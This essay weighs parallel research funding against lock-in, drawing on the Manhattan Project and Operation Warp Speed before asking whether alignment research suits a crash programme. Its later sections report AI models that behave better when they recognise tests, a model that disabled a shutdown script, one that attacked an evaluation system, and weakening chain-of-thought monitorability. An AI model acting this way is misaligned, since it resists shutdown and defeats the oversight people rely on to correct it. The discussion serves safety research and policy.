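On the uranium side, the managers had dismissed thermal diffusion at the start, but Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the navy, outside the project. In June, Oppenheimer had suggested that the process could enrich uranium slightly and feed the result to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By April 1945 the managers had decided to send uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion and finally electromagnetic separation.

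Los Alamos finalised the implosion design around February 1945 and tested it in the desert on 16 July. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

Lenfle's main point is that the managers stopped treating the methods as competitors. After the crisis they moved people between methods, added one they had rejected, and used three rival methods in sequence. This was possible because every process produced slightly more concentrated uranium, so one plant could use another's output. Lenfle also thinks somebody had to see the whole project and have the power to rearrange it. Central direction, despite its risks, is why a backup got most of a laboratory within two weeks.

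In late 1942, after mechanical trouble, the project's leaders dropped one approach, the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that heavier molecules move outwards. Gaseous diffusion then became the standard American method, and the last American diffusion plant did not close until 2013, although centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity. Dropping the centrifuge was sensible in 1942, since engineers needed many more years to make it work well. But even this programme left the country with a dominant approach that was not the best one in the long run.

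### When is it worth paying twice?

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, cited the bomb project in criticising how the air force developed weapons. Air force planners tried to specify a whole system before development began, and treated work on rival designs as waste. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued mathematically for paying for several designs through the cheap early stages, then dropping the weaker ones as estimates improved. He published the theory in an economics journal in 1961, but warned that the model was much too crude to give reliable numbers.

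Suppose, for example, that the cost of finishing a weapon varies between designs along a bell curve, with an average of $1 billion and a standard deviation of $200 million, and that nobody can tell which design is cheap without building a prototype. With two prototypes, choosing the cheaper design saves $113 million on average. A third prototype saves another $56 million, a fourth $37 million and a fifth $27 million. If each prototype costs $30 million, the air force should build four. If each costs $150 million, it should build only one. It should build seven if prototypes cost $30 million but the standard deviation is $400 million.

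Parallel work is worthwhile when the advance is large, when people don't know which route is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Lenfle reports that RAND's researchers found the benefit usually fell off quickly after three or four attempts. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) distinguishes two benefits, better information and a hedge against failure. The difference matters for a budget because a director can get the information by starting two approaches but has a hedge only while both could still be finished.

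Nelson thought several options should be developed in parallel when the science could not show which was best and there was no time to try them one after another. With plenty of time, he would do more background research before developing any of them. Urgency is therefore a reason to fund several approaches. It leads to a premature choice of one when the director is short of money as well as time, or does not admit how uncertain the choice is.

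Some urgent programmes need rival approaches less than others. In *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016) contrast the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the navy's submarine-launched missile. Polaris's managers focused on controlling a single design process. The researchers attribute the difference to how the knowledge behind each project was structured.

### The arithmetic of several attempts

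Suppose each approach has a probability p of working, whatever happens to the others. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all n approaches fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30 per cent, two approaches give a 51 per cent chance of success and four give 76 per cent.

The number of approaches worth funding depends on each one's chance of success as well as the value of success. If success is worth 20 times the cost of one attempt, it pays to fund three approaches if each has a 70 per cent chance of working, and six if each has a 30 per cent chance. A lower chance of success is therefore usually a reason to fund more approaches, unless the chance is so low that even the first is not worth its cost.

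The formula is too optimistic when approaches can fail for the same reason. Suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, none works. Each approach still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of n approaches works is ½ × (1 − 0.4ⁿ).

| Number of approaches | Independent | All relying on one assumption |
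|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Ten approaches that share the assumption are slightly less likely to produce a success than two that don't. If a director already has four that share it, adding a fifth raises the chance that at least one works by less than one percentage point. Adding an unrelated approach with only a 10 per cent chance of working raises it by five points. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time would nearly always wrongly choose the fifth similar approach, because the unrelated one looks only a third as likely to succeed.

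Independent teams also make it less likely that bad luck ends a good approach. The planner who dropped a new approach as soon as its failures outnumbered its successes had a 3/7 chance, or 43 per cent, of wrongly abandoning the better one. If four teams try the better approach and each decides for itself when to stop, the chance that all four abandon it is (3/7)⁴, or about 3 per cent. If the approach is bad, the four teams together waste about two successes' worth of work, compared with half a success's worth for the single planner.

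This protection depends on the teams making separate decisions. If one director adds up their results after every project and applies the same rule to the total, the chance of abandoning the good approach returns to 43 per cent. A shared fault in measurement also weakens the protection. If there is a 20 per cent chance that all four teams use a test that marks good results as failures, they all abandon the good approach about 23 per cent of the time, and hiring more teams cannot bring that below 20 per cent.

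### Six vaccines at once

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Its scientists had looked at more than 70 possible vaccines. The programme's leaders planned to back eight, two on each of four platforms, according to an article they wrote that is quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. A platform is a general method of making vaccines that scientists can adapt to a new virus.

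The US COVID-19 vaccine programme ended up with six vaccines on three platforms, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by GAO, the congressional auditor. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a piece of the virus. Viral vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself. Only the protein platform had already produced licensed vaccines in the United States. The spending figures below come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

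| Company | Platform | Federal money committed by March 2021 | Protection in main trial | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $6.0 billion | 95% | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $5.3 billion | 94% | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $2.1 billion | 66% | Authorised February 2021, paused in April over rare blood clots |
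| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.6 billion | 76% | Never authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 90% | Authorised July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.2 billion | Trial began May 2021 | Never authorised |

Adding $1.5 billion for supplies, factories and distribution brought the total to about $20 billion. Rappler later reported that the total had passed $30 billion, including money for vaccines that Americans never received.

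If officials had insisted on a proven platform, they would have backed only Novavax and Sanofi. Novavax began its large American trial on 28 December 2020, two weeks after the first Americans outside a trial received Pfizer's vaccine. Backing only the proven platform would have been the mistake Conant feared in 1942. The United States avoided it by paying for several vaccines, some of which it turned out not to need.

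Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi received government money to develop their vaccines, while Pfizer had only a contract to sell doses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Another federal programme supported a vaccine from Merck, which the company dropped in January 2021 because it did not work well enough. Warp Speed also paid for some large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. This risked wasting millions of doses, but it meant a successful vaccine would be ready to ship.

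All six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein, so they were less independent than their three platforms suggest. If the spike protein had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed. Research on related coronaviruses had given scientists good reason to trust the target, so this shared assumption was much safer than the 50 per cent one in the example above. Warp Speed did not fund vaccines made from the whole inactivated virus, but Chinese and Indian companies developed them, so there was more variety worldwide than in the American programme.

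Making two attempts on the same platform also helped. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, but it prevented only 47 per cent of cases. A government that had backed only CureVac's mRNA vaccine might have concluded that the platform didn't work.

Most of these approaches existed before the crash programme. Figures in CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA* imply that the US government spent about $340 million on mRNA technology before the pandemic. Of the public money that followed, 92 per cent bought doses, 7 per cent paid for clinical trials and less than 1 per cent went to manufacturing and to basic and translational science. Warp Speed was very good at choosing between approaches that slower research had already created, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can create new ones quickly.

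### Money, a goal and a test

Both programmes had enough money to fund approaches that failed. Manhattan Project spending reached about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, and no backup in either programme had to rely on money left over from the favoured approach. American fusion researchers, by contrast, lost their big mirror machine before they could use it.

Everyone in these programmes also agreed on what would count as success. Groves could compare uranium plants by how much uranium-235 they produced. The government-supported vaccine trials measured roughly the same outcome, symptomatic illness, and one panel of experts oversaw their safety and data. The drug regulator had said in advance that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, with statistical evidence that the true figure was above 30 per cent. The AEC's reactor programme did not have an agreed measure of success,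 because the navy and the utilities wanted different things from a reactor.

Having a clear test was probably the most important condition. Observers can see whether a bomb explodes, and researchers can count infections in a vaccine trial. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,500 volunteers, 170 people fell ill, 162 who had received a placebo and 8 who had received the vaccine. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162). Supporters of another vaccine platform could not plausibly dismiss that result.

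The most useful test in the Manhattan Project was a set of measurements on small samples of plutonium, which ruled out the gun design for plutonium more than a year before the bombs were due. The measurements cost very little compared with the $390 million plutonium programme, and they gave Oppenheimer enough time to switch designs and a reason he could defend to Groves. The cancer virus programme had money and a clear goal but no such test. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a precise test, but it measured the wrong thing.

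Parallel funding can keep several approaches alive, but without a good test it doesn't show which one to choose. The director then has to split the money indefinitely or choose by reputation. The formula for several attempts is also much less useful, because it gives the chance that at least one approach works, which is higher than the chance that somebody recognises the one that does.

These two programmes show that urgency and central direction don't always force a programme onto a single approach. But two successes can't show how often keeping several approaches alive fails.

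### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Many people doubt that the atomic bomb is a good guide to AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts the comparison as a warning about concentrated power, since an American president alone can order a nuclear launch and the heads of a few companies decide which AI models to release. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Unlike a launch, which kills people directly, a released model does its harm later, through the many people who may misuse it. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with the dangers, and a programme that officials think of as a race would leave less.

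Other critics object to organising AI work like the Manhattan Project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that governments can no longer hope to monopolise AI, as they tried to with fission. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think that a secret military programme would lose the public's trust and encourage a race with China. They prefer a programme like the Apollo Moon landings, which was public and civilian and took about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project. They also want the government to fund technical approaches that companies neglect.

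These are good reasons not to copy the secrecy or the race, but the case for parallel approaches depends on neither. Warp Speed worked through private companies that published their trial plans, and it backed several approaches for the same reason Groves did. Politicians who cite the Manhattan Project mostly copy its pace and scale. CAFE reports that President Trump, in his order launching the Genesis Mission, called it "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. A government that also copied the rival factories and the spare bomb design would be less likely to lock in one approach.

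Poneman's objection does affect the management lesson. Groves could reassign almost all the relevant American specialists because they worked for him. The director of an alignment programme could not reassign researchers at private companies or in other countries. That would make a sudden change of course harder, but people outside the programme could continue work the director had dropped, as Abelson did.

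A more serious difference is that the physicists agreed on more beforehand. By 1940 they had published the main facts about fission. Equally able physicists still made conflicting predictions, but they knew which measurements would show who was right. Alignment researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like, so a programme might have to fund rival definitions of success as well as rival methods.

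The arithmetic also changes once AI systems are in use. For a bomb or a vaccine, one success was enough, and a failure in testing mostly wasted money. An alignment method helps only if the companies building powerful systems adopt it, and a method that fails after release could do serious harm. Suppose ten companies release systems using ten different methods, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a disastrous failure. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Variety is therefore much safer in research than in deployment, provided that tests can find the bad methods before release. Plutonium behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it, but it is far from clear that alignment researchers can rely on an AI system to do so.

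## Is alignment research ready for a large programme, or already stuck?

Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success. Some want methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes, even if it reaches superintelligence and greatly surpasses the best people at every intellectual task. Others would settle for making the first superintelligent systems reliable enough to help align their successors, which may be much easier. Researchers also disagree about whether a system must share human values or whether it is enough that it always follows its instructions, whatever its underlying goals.

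Alignment research has no paradigm in Kuhn's sense, and many of its members call it pre-paradigmatic. Two competent reviewers can read the same paper, for example on making a chatbot admit its mistakes, and disagree about whether it is progress on the central problem or product development. It is good for a government that no single framework dominates the field yet. But a large programme can't fund everything, so its managers would have to decide which questions matter before researchers had agreed on them.

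### How would anyone know the field was ready?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI was one Manhattan Project away. Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", or how far people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a few deep ideas in sequence, and hiring thousands of people won't make those ideas come faster. They think that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 physicists had reached the stage that Levin and Maas call the runway. They had broken the problem into parts such as enrichment and metallurgy, and money could speed up work on each one.

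They list six signs that a field has reached it. They had AGI in mind, but the list suits alignment quite well.

The first sign is a set of sub-problems that people could solve separately and that would together solve the whole problem. Alignment has plenty of sub-problems, but nobody knows whether solving them all would solve alignment. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory, names five areas it would like to combine, and knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. It hopes that the areas will fill each other's gaps. For example, a theory of learning might show when in training a developer can most easily change a model's behaviour but not what behaviour to aim for, and supervision by other AI systems might fill that gap.

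Levin and Maas also look for a known relation between resources and results. For years, AI developers have been able to forecast fairly well how much better a model will get at predicting text with more data and computing power, but nobody has a similar relation for safety.

Another sign of readiness is that progress depends on things money can buy in bulk. This matters because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of ideas. Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, thought that philanthropic money was plentiful and that senior researchers' time was the tightest constraint. Resolution describes the same shortage in 2026. But AI systems can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, so a research group can buy some work that it used to have to hire people to do. Of the six signs, this one has probably changed most since 2020.

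Researchers can pursue several different approaches to alignment at once, which is the field's best qualification for a large programme. How quickly they get feedback depends on the question. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working on current models. But nobody can test a method on a superintelligent system until one exists, and a failure then could be a disaster.

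The last sign is how people with inside knowledge have acted. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Both sides evidently thought that money could now buy progress in alignment. But $52 million of the $160 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs, so they were less sure how fast it could use the money.

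By these standards, alignment research isn't ready for a crash programme to produce a finished solution, and van Merwijk's view in 2022 that no adequate roadmap existed still seems right. But researchers can pursue several approaches in parallel and get quick feedback on some questions, which are good reasons to spend more on exploring.

The behaviour of insiders has been an unreliable sign, though. In 2020 Levin and Maas took it as strong evidence that AGI had not reached the runway. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They thought it less likely that developers could reach AGI mainly by scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Scaling then took AI much further than the consensus among insiders implied. Governments, on the other hand, can be too optimistic. Levin and Maas think the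 managers of the American Strategic Computing Initiative wrongly believed in 1983 that they were already on the runway.

### Under the streetlight

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that the field had begun to form the wrong paradigm. He compared most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

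His main explanation is a selection effect. Alice, a hypothetical new researcher, works for a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

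Suppose that 60 per cent of the people working on hard problems give up or lose their funding each year, compared with 20 per cent of those working on tractable ones, and that newcomers split evenly between the two. Three-quarters of the field will end up working on tractable problems, even though nobody decided that those problems mattered more. Wentworth accepts that this could happen even if the tractable problems were the right ones. The number of people working on an approach is therefore weak evidence of its value.

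Wentworth thinks individual researchers also avoid the hard problems. The third researcher in his example, Carol, notices that a capable enough system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make all the usual feedback worthless. She can't see where to start, so she turns to an easier version of the problem and finds a reason to think it will help. Companies add their own bias, because a chief executive who wants both a safety plan and a lead in the AI race will prefer experts whose views allow racing. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc and keeping them mostly apart from the existing field.

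Wentworth assumes that most current work misses the hard problems, and refers sceptics to other essays. In one of these, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) went through various researchers' plans and judged that the wider field was basically not working on the problem he considered hard. A later reviewer called Wentworth's post unhelpful on balance, saying that he was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a researcher who tries not to avoid them may still spend ten years on an irrelevant one.

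The selection effect is more convincing than the psychological explanation, and it matters more for a government. The same mechanism makes Cowan's planner drop a good approach after a few early failures. A crash programme with annual reviews would increase the penalty for having nothing to show after a year, pushing more people towards tractable problems.

### Does work on current models count?

In June 2026, a short post, *PSA*, went further and said that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence. It named as exceptions the Alignment Research Center (a small theory group), Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. It said most other safety researchers were measuring what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy or studying how models misbehave. The two people who wrote it don't work on alignment themselves,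 and they later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

In a reply, one writer estimated that "probably a few hundred" people do direct alignment work. They include people who develop ways to supervise models on difficult tasks, study how training in one setting affects behaviour in another, or look inside models. Many of them hope to align systems slightly more capable than people and then improve their methods as they go. The writer agreed that machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalue methods that would work at any level of capability, but thought it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help.

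The two sides roughly agree on who is doing what, but disagree about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones.

People who work on current models reply that early progress often looks superficial. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it could write a passable news story about unicorns, and many academics took little interest. It wasn't clear whether it was a first step towards general intelligence or an amusing trick. The same basic approach at a much larger scale led to today's models. Interpretability could be at a similar stage. But plenty of other unimpressive beginnings led nowhere, including the expert systems of the 1980s, so the comparison with GPT-2 can't show whether interpretability will succeed.

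A stronger argument is that work on current models has already produced methods that have lasted. Training on human feedback began with simple simulated robots and computer games, and Resolution calls it the main alignment technique in use today, even though it is critical of purely empirical research. The critics answer that it works because people can still judge most of what a model does. They also fear that a method that depends on the model being weak will seem to work well until it fails.

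Theory without experiments has a poor record in most sciences. Some alignment theorists accept this and still prefer theory, because the decisive experiment would require building the dangerous system first. Neither theorists nor experimentalists can settle the disagreement with the evidence available now.

### What would earlier programmes have bought?

Researchers' writing from 2016, 2022 and early 2024 gives a fair idea of what a government crash programme for alignment would have funded if it had started at any of those times.

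| Launch | Likely purchases | What happened to them | What it might have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mathematical theory of ideal agents, safety of game-playing systems | Theory advanced slowly, and language models replaced game-players as the main concern | Human feedback as a way to train language models |
| 2022 | Interpretability of neurons and circuits, eliciting latent knowledge, more human feedback | Interpretability changed its unit of study, latent knowledge remained unsolved, human feedback became standard | Monitoring of models' written reasoning |
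| Early 2024 | Sparse autoencoders | Simpler tools beat them on practical tasks | Simple probes and steering |

In 2016 the most impressive AI systems were ones that learned to play games, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players that March. Two research agendas were in circulation, and a government would probably have funded both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published that June, listed practical problems, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it not to.

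MIRI made some progress on its theory but grew very pessimistic about finishing in time, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. *Concrete Problems* has held up better. It warned that systems might find ways to score well without doing the task, and developers now deal with this daily, though experiments on robots in small simulated worlds have become much less important. In 2017 two of the people who wrote the paper helped publish the method of training on human feedback. A programme that had funded them and let them change direction would have got the most useful alignment method of the next few years, but it might not have if it had held them to a plan for cleaning robots.

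By 2022 language models had become the main focus of alignment research. Nanda was most excited about interpretability and inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model ends up with the goals its developers intended. The Alignment Research Center had just set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and offered prizes for ideas. A programme launched that year would probably have hired people to study single neurons and small circuits, much as Hammond proposed in 2023. It could hardly have planned to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, because the first models trained to reason at length did not appear until late 2024. This monitoring is now one of the main ways developers check on AI agents.

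The 2016 and 2022 programmes would both have produced useful work. Much of what they would have missed became important because AI changed in ways no review panel could have foreseen. Researchers in an alignment programme therefore risk becoming expert in a kind of machine that companies stop building, a risk that reactor designers mostly didn't face.

These are guesses from a handful of documents, and missed opportunities are easy to spot in hindsight. A well-run programme would also have adjusted along the way. The evidence for early 2024 is much better, because one leading team published its plans and later its regrets.

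### A favourite method meets a cheap test

At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the list by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept, so that people could see which concepts a model was using. Anthropic published striking early results in October 2023.

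In April 2024 Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on the autoencoders themselves. The method was the hot topic in interpretability for about a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, yet relatively few studies compared it rigorously with simpler tools. Most studies instead measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the original numbers. A programme launched that spring would almost certainly have made sparse autoencoders a centrepiece.

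In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, detecting users who were asking a model for help with something harmful. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with tricks meant to get past a model's safeguards, and altered other requests so that they looked harmful but weren't. They left some of the tricks out of the training examples to test the detectors on tricks they hadn't seen.

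The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used one pattern from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 patterns it could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the autoencoder detectors to do better than the probe, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less affected by accidental features of the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising.

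Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but they didn't call the method useless. It had helped them find flaws in their own data, such as formatting differences that revealed which requests were harmful. Other researchers have used it to uncover a goal deliberately trained into a model.

This was an informative test. It used fewer than 9,000 prompts and a small model that anyone can download, so it cost almost nothing compared with a national programme. Somebody could have run it a year earlier. If a government had signed five-year contracts for sparse autoencoders in April 2024, the negative result would have come 11 months later, with four years of contracts still to run.

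That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would start from specific safety problems, trying the simplest methods first. It thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by pursuing a more accurate reconstruction, because nobody knew how much accuracy would be enough or what it would make possible. It now wants each project to use a proxy task, an objective test on current models that stands in for the real goal.

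Critics see this as another case of researchers looking where it is easiest to look. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), looking inside models takes extra work, but researchers who do it must now beat methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beats them, and it may not add to anyone's understanding. Another critic asked whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and doesn't rule out that the more ambitious goal would work with enough time. By the end of 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as an approach in its own right, so it may already be becoming the next approach that researchers crowd into.

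A leading team dropped its favourite method about 17 months after the first exciting results. That is very quick by the standards of nuclear reactors or Alzheimer's research, and suggests that the field isn't stuck on particular methods. It is more firmly committed to a general approach, which is to experiment on whatever models companies currently sell. That approach could be hard to leave, but nobody has shown that another would have done better with the same support.

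### Can anyone tell whether a method has worked?

Interpretability researchers could learn from a quick test because they had labelled the harmful requests themselves and so knew the right answers. They can run a similar test for hidden goals, in which one group trains a model to pursue a secret aim and a second group tries to find out what it is. These tests are a good way to compare tools, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

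Testing whether a new model is aligned is much harder, because nobody knows the answer in advance and the model may recognise the test. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and took the most ethical action when it did. When Anthropic's researchers found the internal pattern linked to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

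Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Google DeepMind researchers studied cases in which the company's Gemini model disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, to finish its maths problems or to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

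Suppose method A leaves a model misbehaving 8 per cent of the time and method B 2 per cent, but the model behaves perfectly in tests either way. A director would see a misbehaviour rate of zero for both and choose the cheaper method. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal the difference, as it could if they were merely noisy, and ten more approaches tested the same way would also show a rate of zero.

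Models also cheat in evaluations. The AI Security Institute uses a monitor to count attempts, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. In one cybersecurity test that a set-up mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but a test score isn't reliable if the model attacks the test.

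For a time, reading models' written reasoning looked like a way round these problems. A model that thinks in ordinary language may write down its intention to misbehave, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this as a new but fragile opportunity. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked to, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

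The outlook was worse by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI's researchers admit that both measures are imperfect, but together the results suggest that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

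Britain's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for a report on how oversight of AI might decay, which it introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. It then tested new models before release and tracked the properties that make them easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

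So alignment researchers have informative tests for some tools on current models, but no test that shows whether a method will still work on much more capable systems. The tests also go out of date. The regulator could use the same measure of a COVID-19 vaccine from the first trial to the last, but an alignment director who compared approaches in 2026 using what models write in their reasoning might have to discard the comparison a year later.

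### Who pays, and who does the work?

Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked on alignment and perhaps 100,000 on making AI more capable. Three years later, the reply to *PSA* put the number working on alignment at a few hundred. The two counts may use different definitions, so they don't show whether the field has grown, but the field is tiny by either count.

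AI companies employ many of these people and control access to the newest models. Resolution's founders believe that safety research inside the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. The founders have an interest in saying so because they compete with the companies for recruits, but OpenAI has made a related point. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's gift to Britain's Alignment Project by saying that nobody yet knows which approaches will last. OpenAI wants outsiders to work on different methods in case its own fail to scale.

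Philanthropists have recently changed the balance of funding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the Resolution grant its biggest yet in technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Other grants are smaller. Schmidt Sciences has given more than $10 million to 27 projects in AI safety science. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 recipients, mainly for work on biological and cyber risks, AI agents and synthetic content. Resolution expects much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public.

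Resolution plans to spend its grant on theory, related experiments and automation. It wants mathematical reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will behave well elsewhere, such as a proof that running a training method for long enough makes unsafe behaviour very rare. Nobody can prove that for real neural networks, so its researchers will make simplifying assumptions and then try to bring practice closer to those assumptions. They intend to use AI systems for much of the work, and think theory helps because even a rough proof quickly exposes a bad idea.

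This adds variety to the field, but it also concentrates researchers in one organisation with one main funder. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If there are 300 alignment researchers in the world, that would be 13 to 27 per cent of them. To keep its research varied, Resolution will give a few directors a lot of freedom over what they study and whom they hire. It will also give a small part of the grant to outside groups.

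Several of its founders came from the British government. Geoffrey Irving was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and others belonged to the team that ran the Alignment Project. They joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. The government had assembled one of the few groups able to judge a wide range of alignment proposals. A charity that pays well above academic rates then hired several of the group's leading members.

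### Would state money narrow the field or widen it?

A state programme that paid for more experiments on current models would mostly add to what companies already do. It could add more variety by funding theory and work from other disciplines, as the Alignment Project already does, and by paying for long projects that produce no results in the first year.

But experienced researchers are scarcer than money. If a programme hired 100 of 300 existing specialists within a year and put them all on one approach, it would take a third of the field away from their existing work. Higher salaries would move researchers faster but wouldn't increase their number. A rushed programme would also tend to hire whoever was available, and most people with recent experience have been working on the companies' models. So even without deliberately choosing an approach, it would probably reproduce the current mix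 of approaches on a larger scale.

Automation may ease the shortage, but it could narrow the field in another way. AI systems do best at research whose results a computer can check, such as proofs or benchmark scores. Money for automated research will therefore tend to go to questions with checkable answers, repeating Wentworth's selection effect at a faster pace. Resolution admits that current systems lack the judgement to choose which theorems are worth proving, and that some of their mistakes will be very hard to catch.

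A government could do most to widen the field by paying to train people. Resolution doesn't plan to take on researchers who still need close supervision, and worries that its hiring may leave fewer openings for such researchers elsewhere. A state could fund several hundred doctoral and postdoctoral places across many approaches without taking anyone from existing work. Most of those people would need three to five years before they could lead projects, which is longer than the people running a crash programme might think they have.

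## When is speed worth the risk, and how can a programme keep its options open?

It takes years to train new alignment researchers, and the people running a crash programme may believe they have less time than that. If they are right, accepting lock-in can be sensible, because a mediocre approach that is ready in time may be enough, while one that matures a year after the AI systems it was meant to make safe is of very little use.

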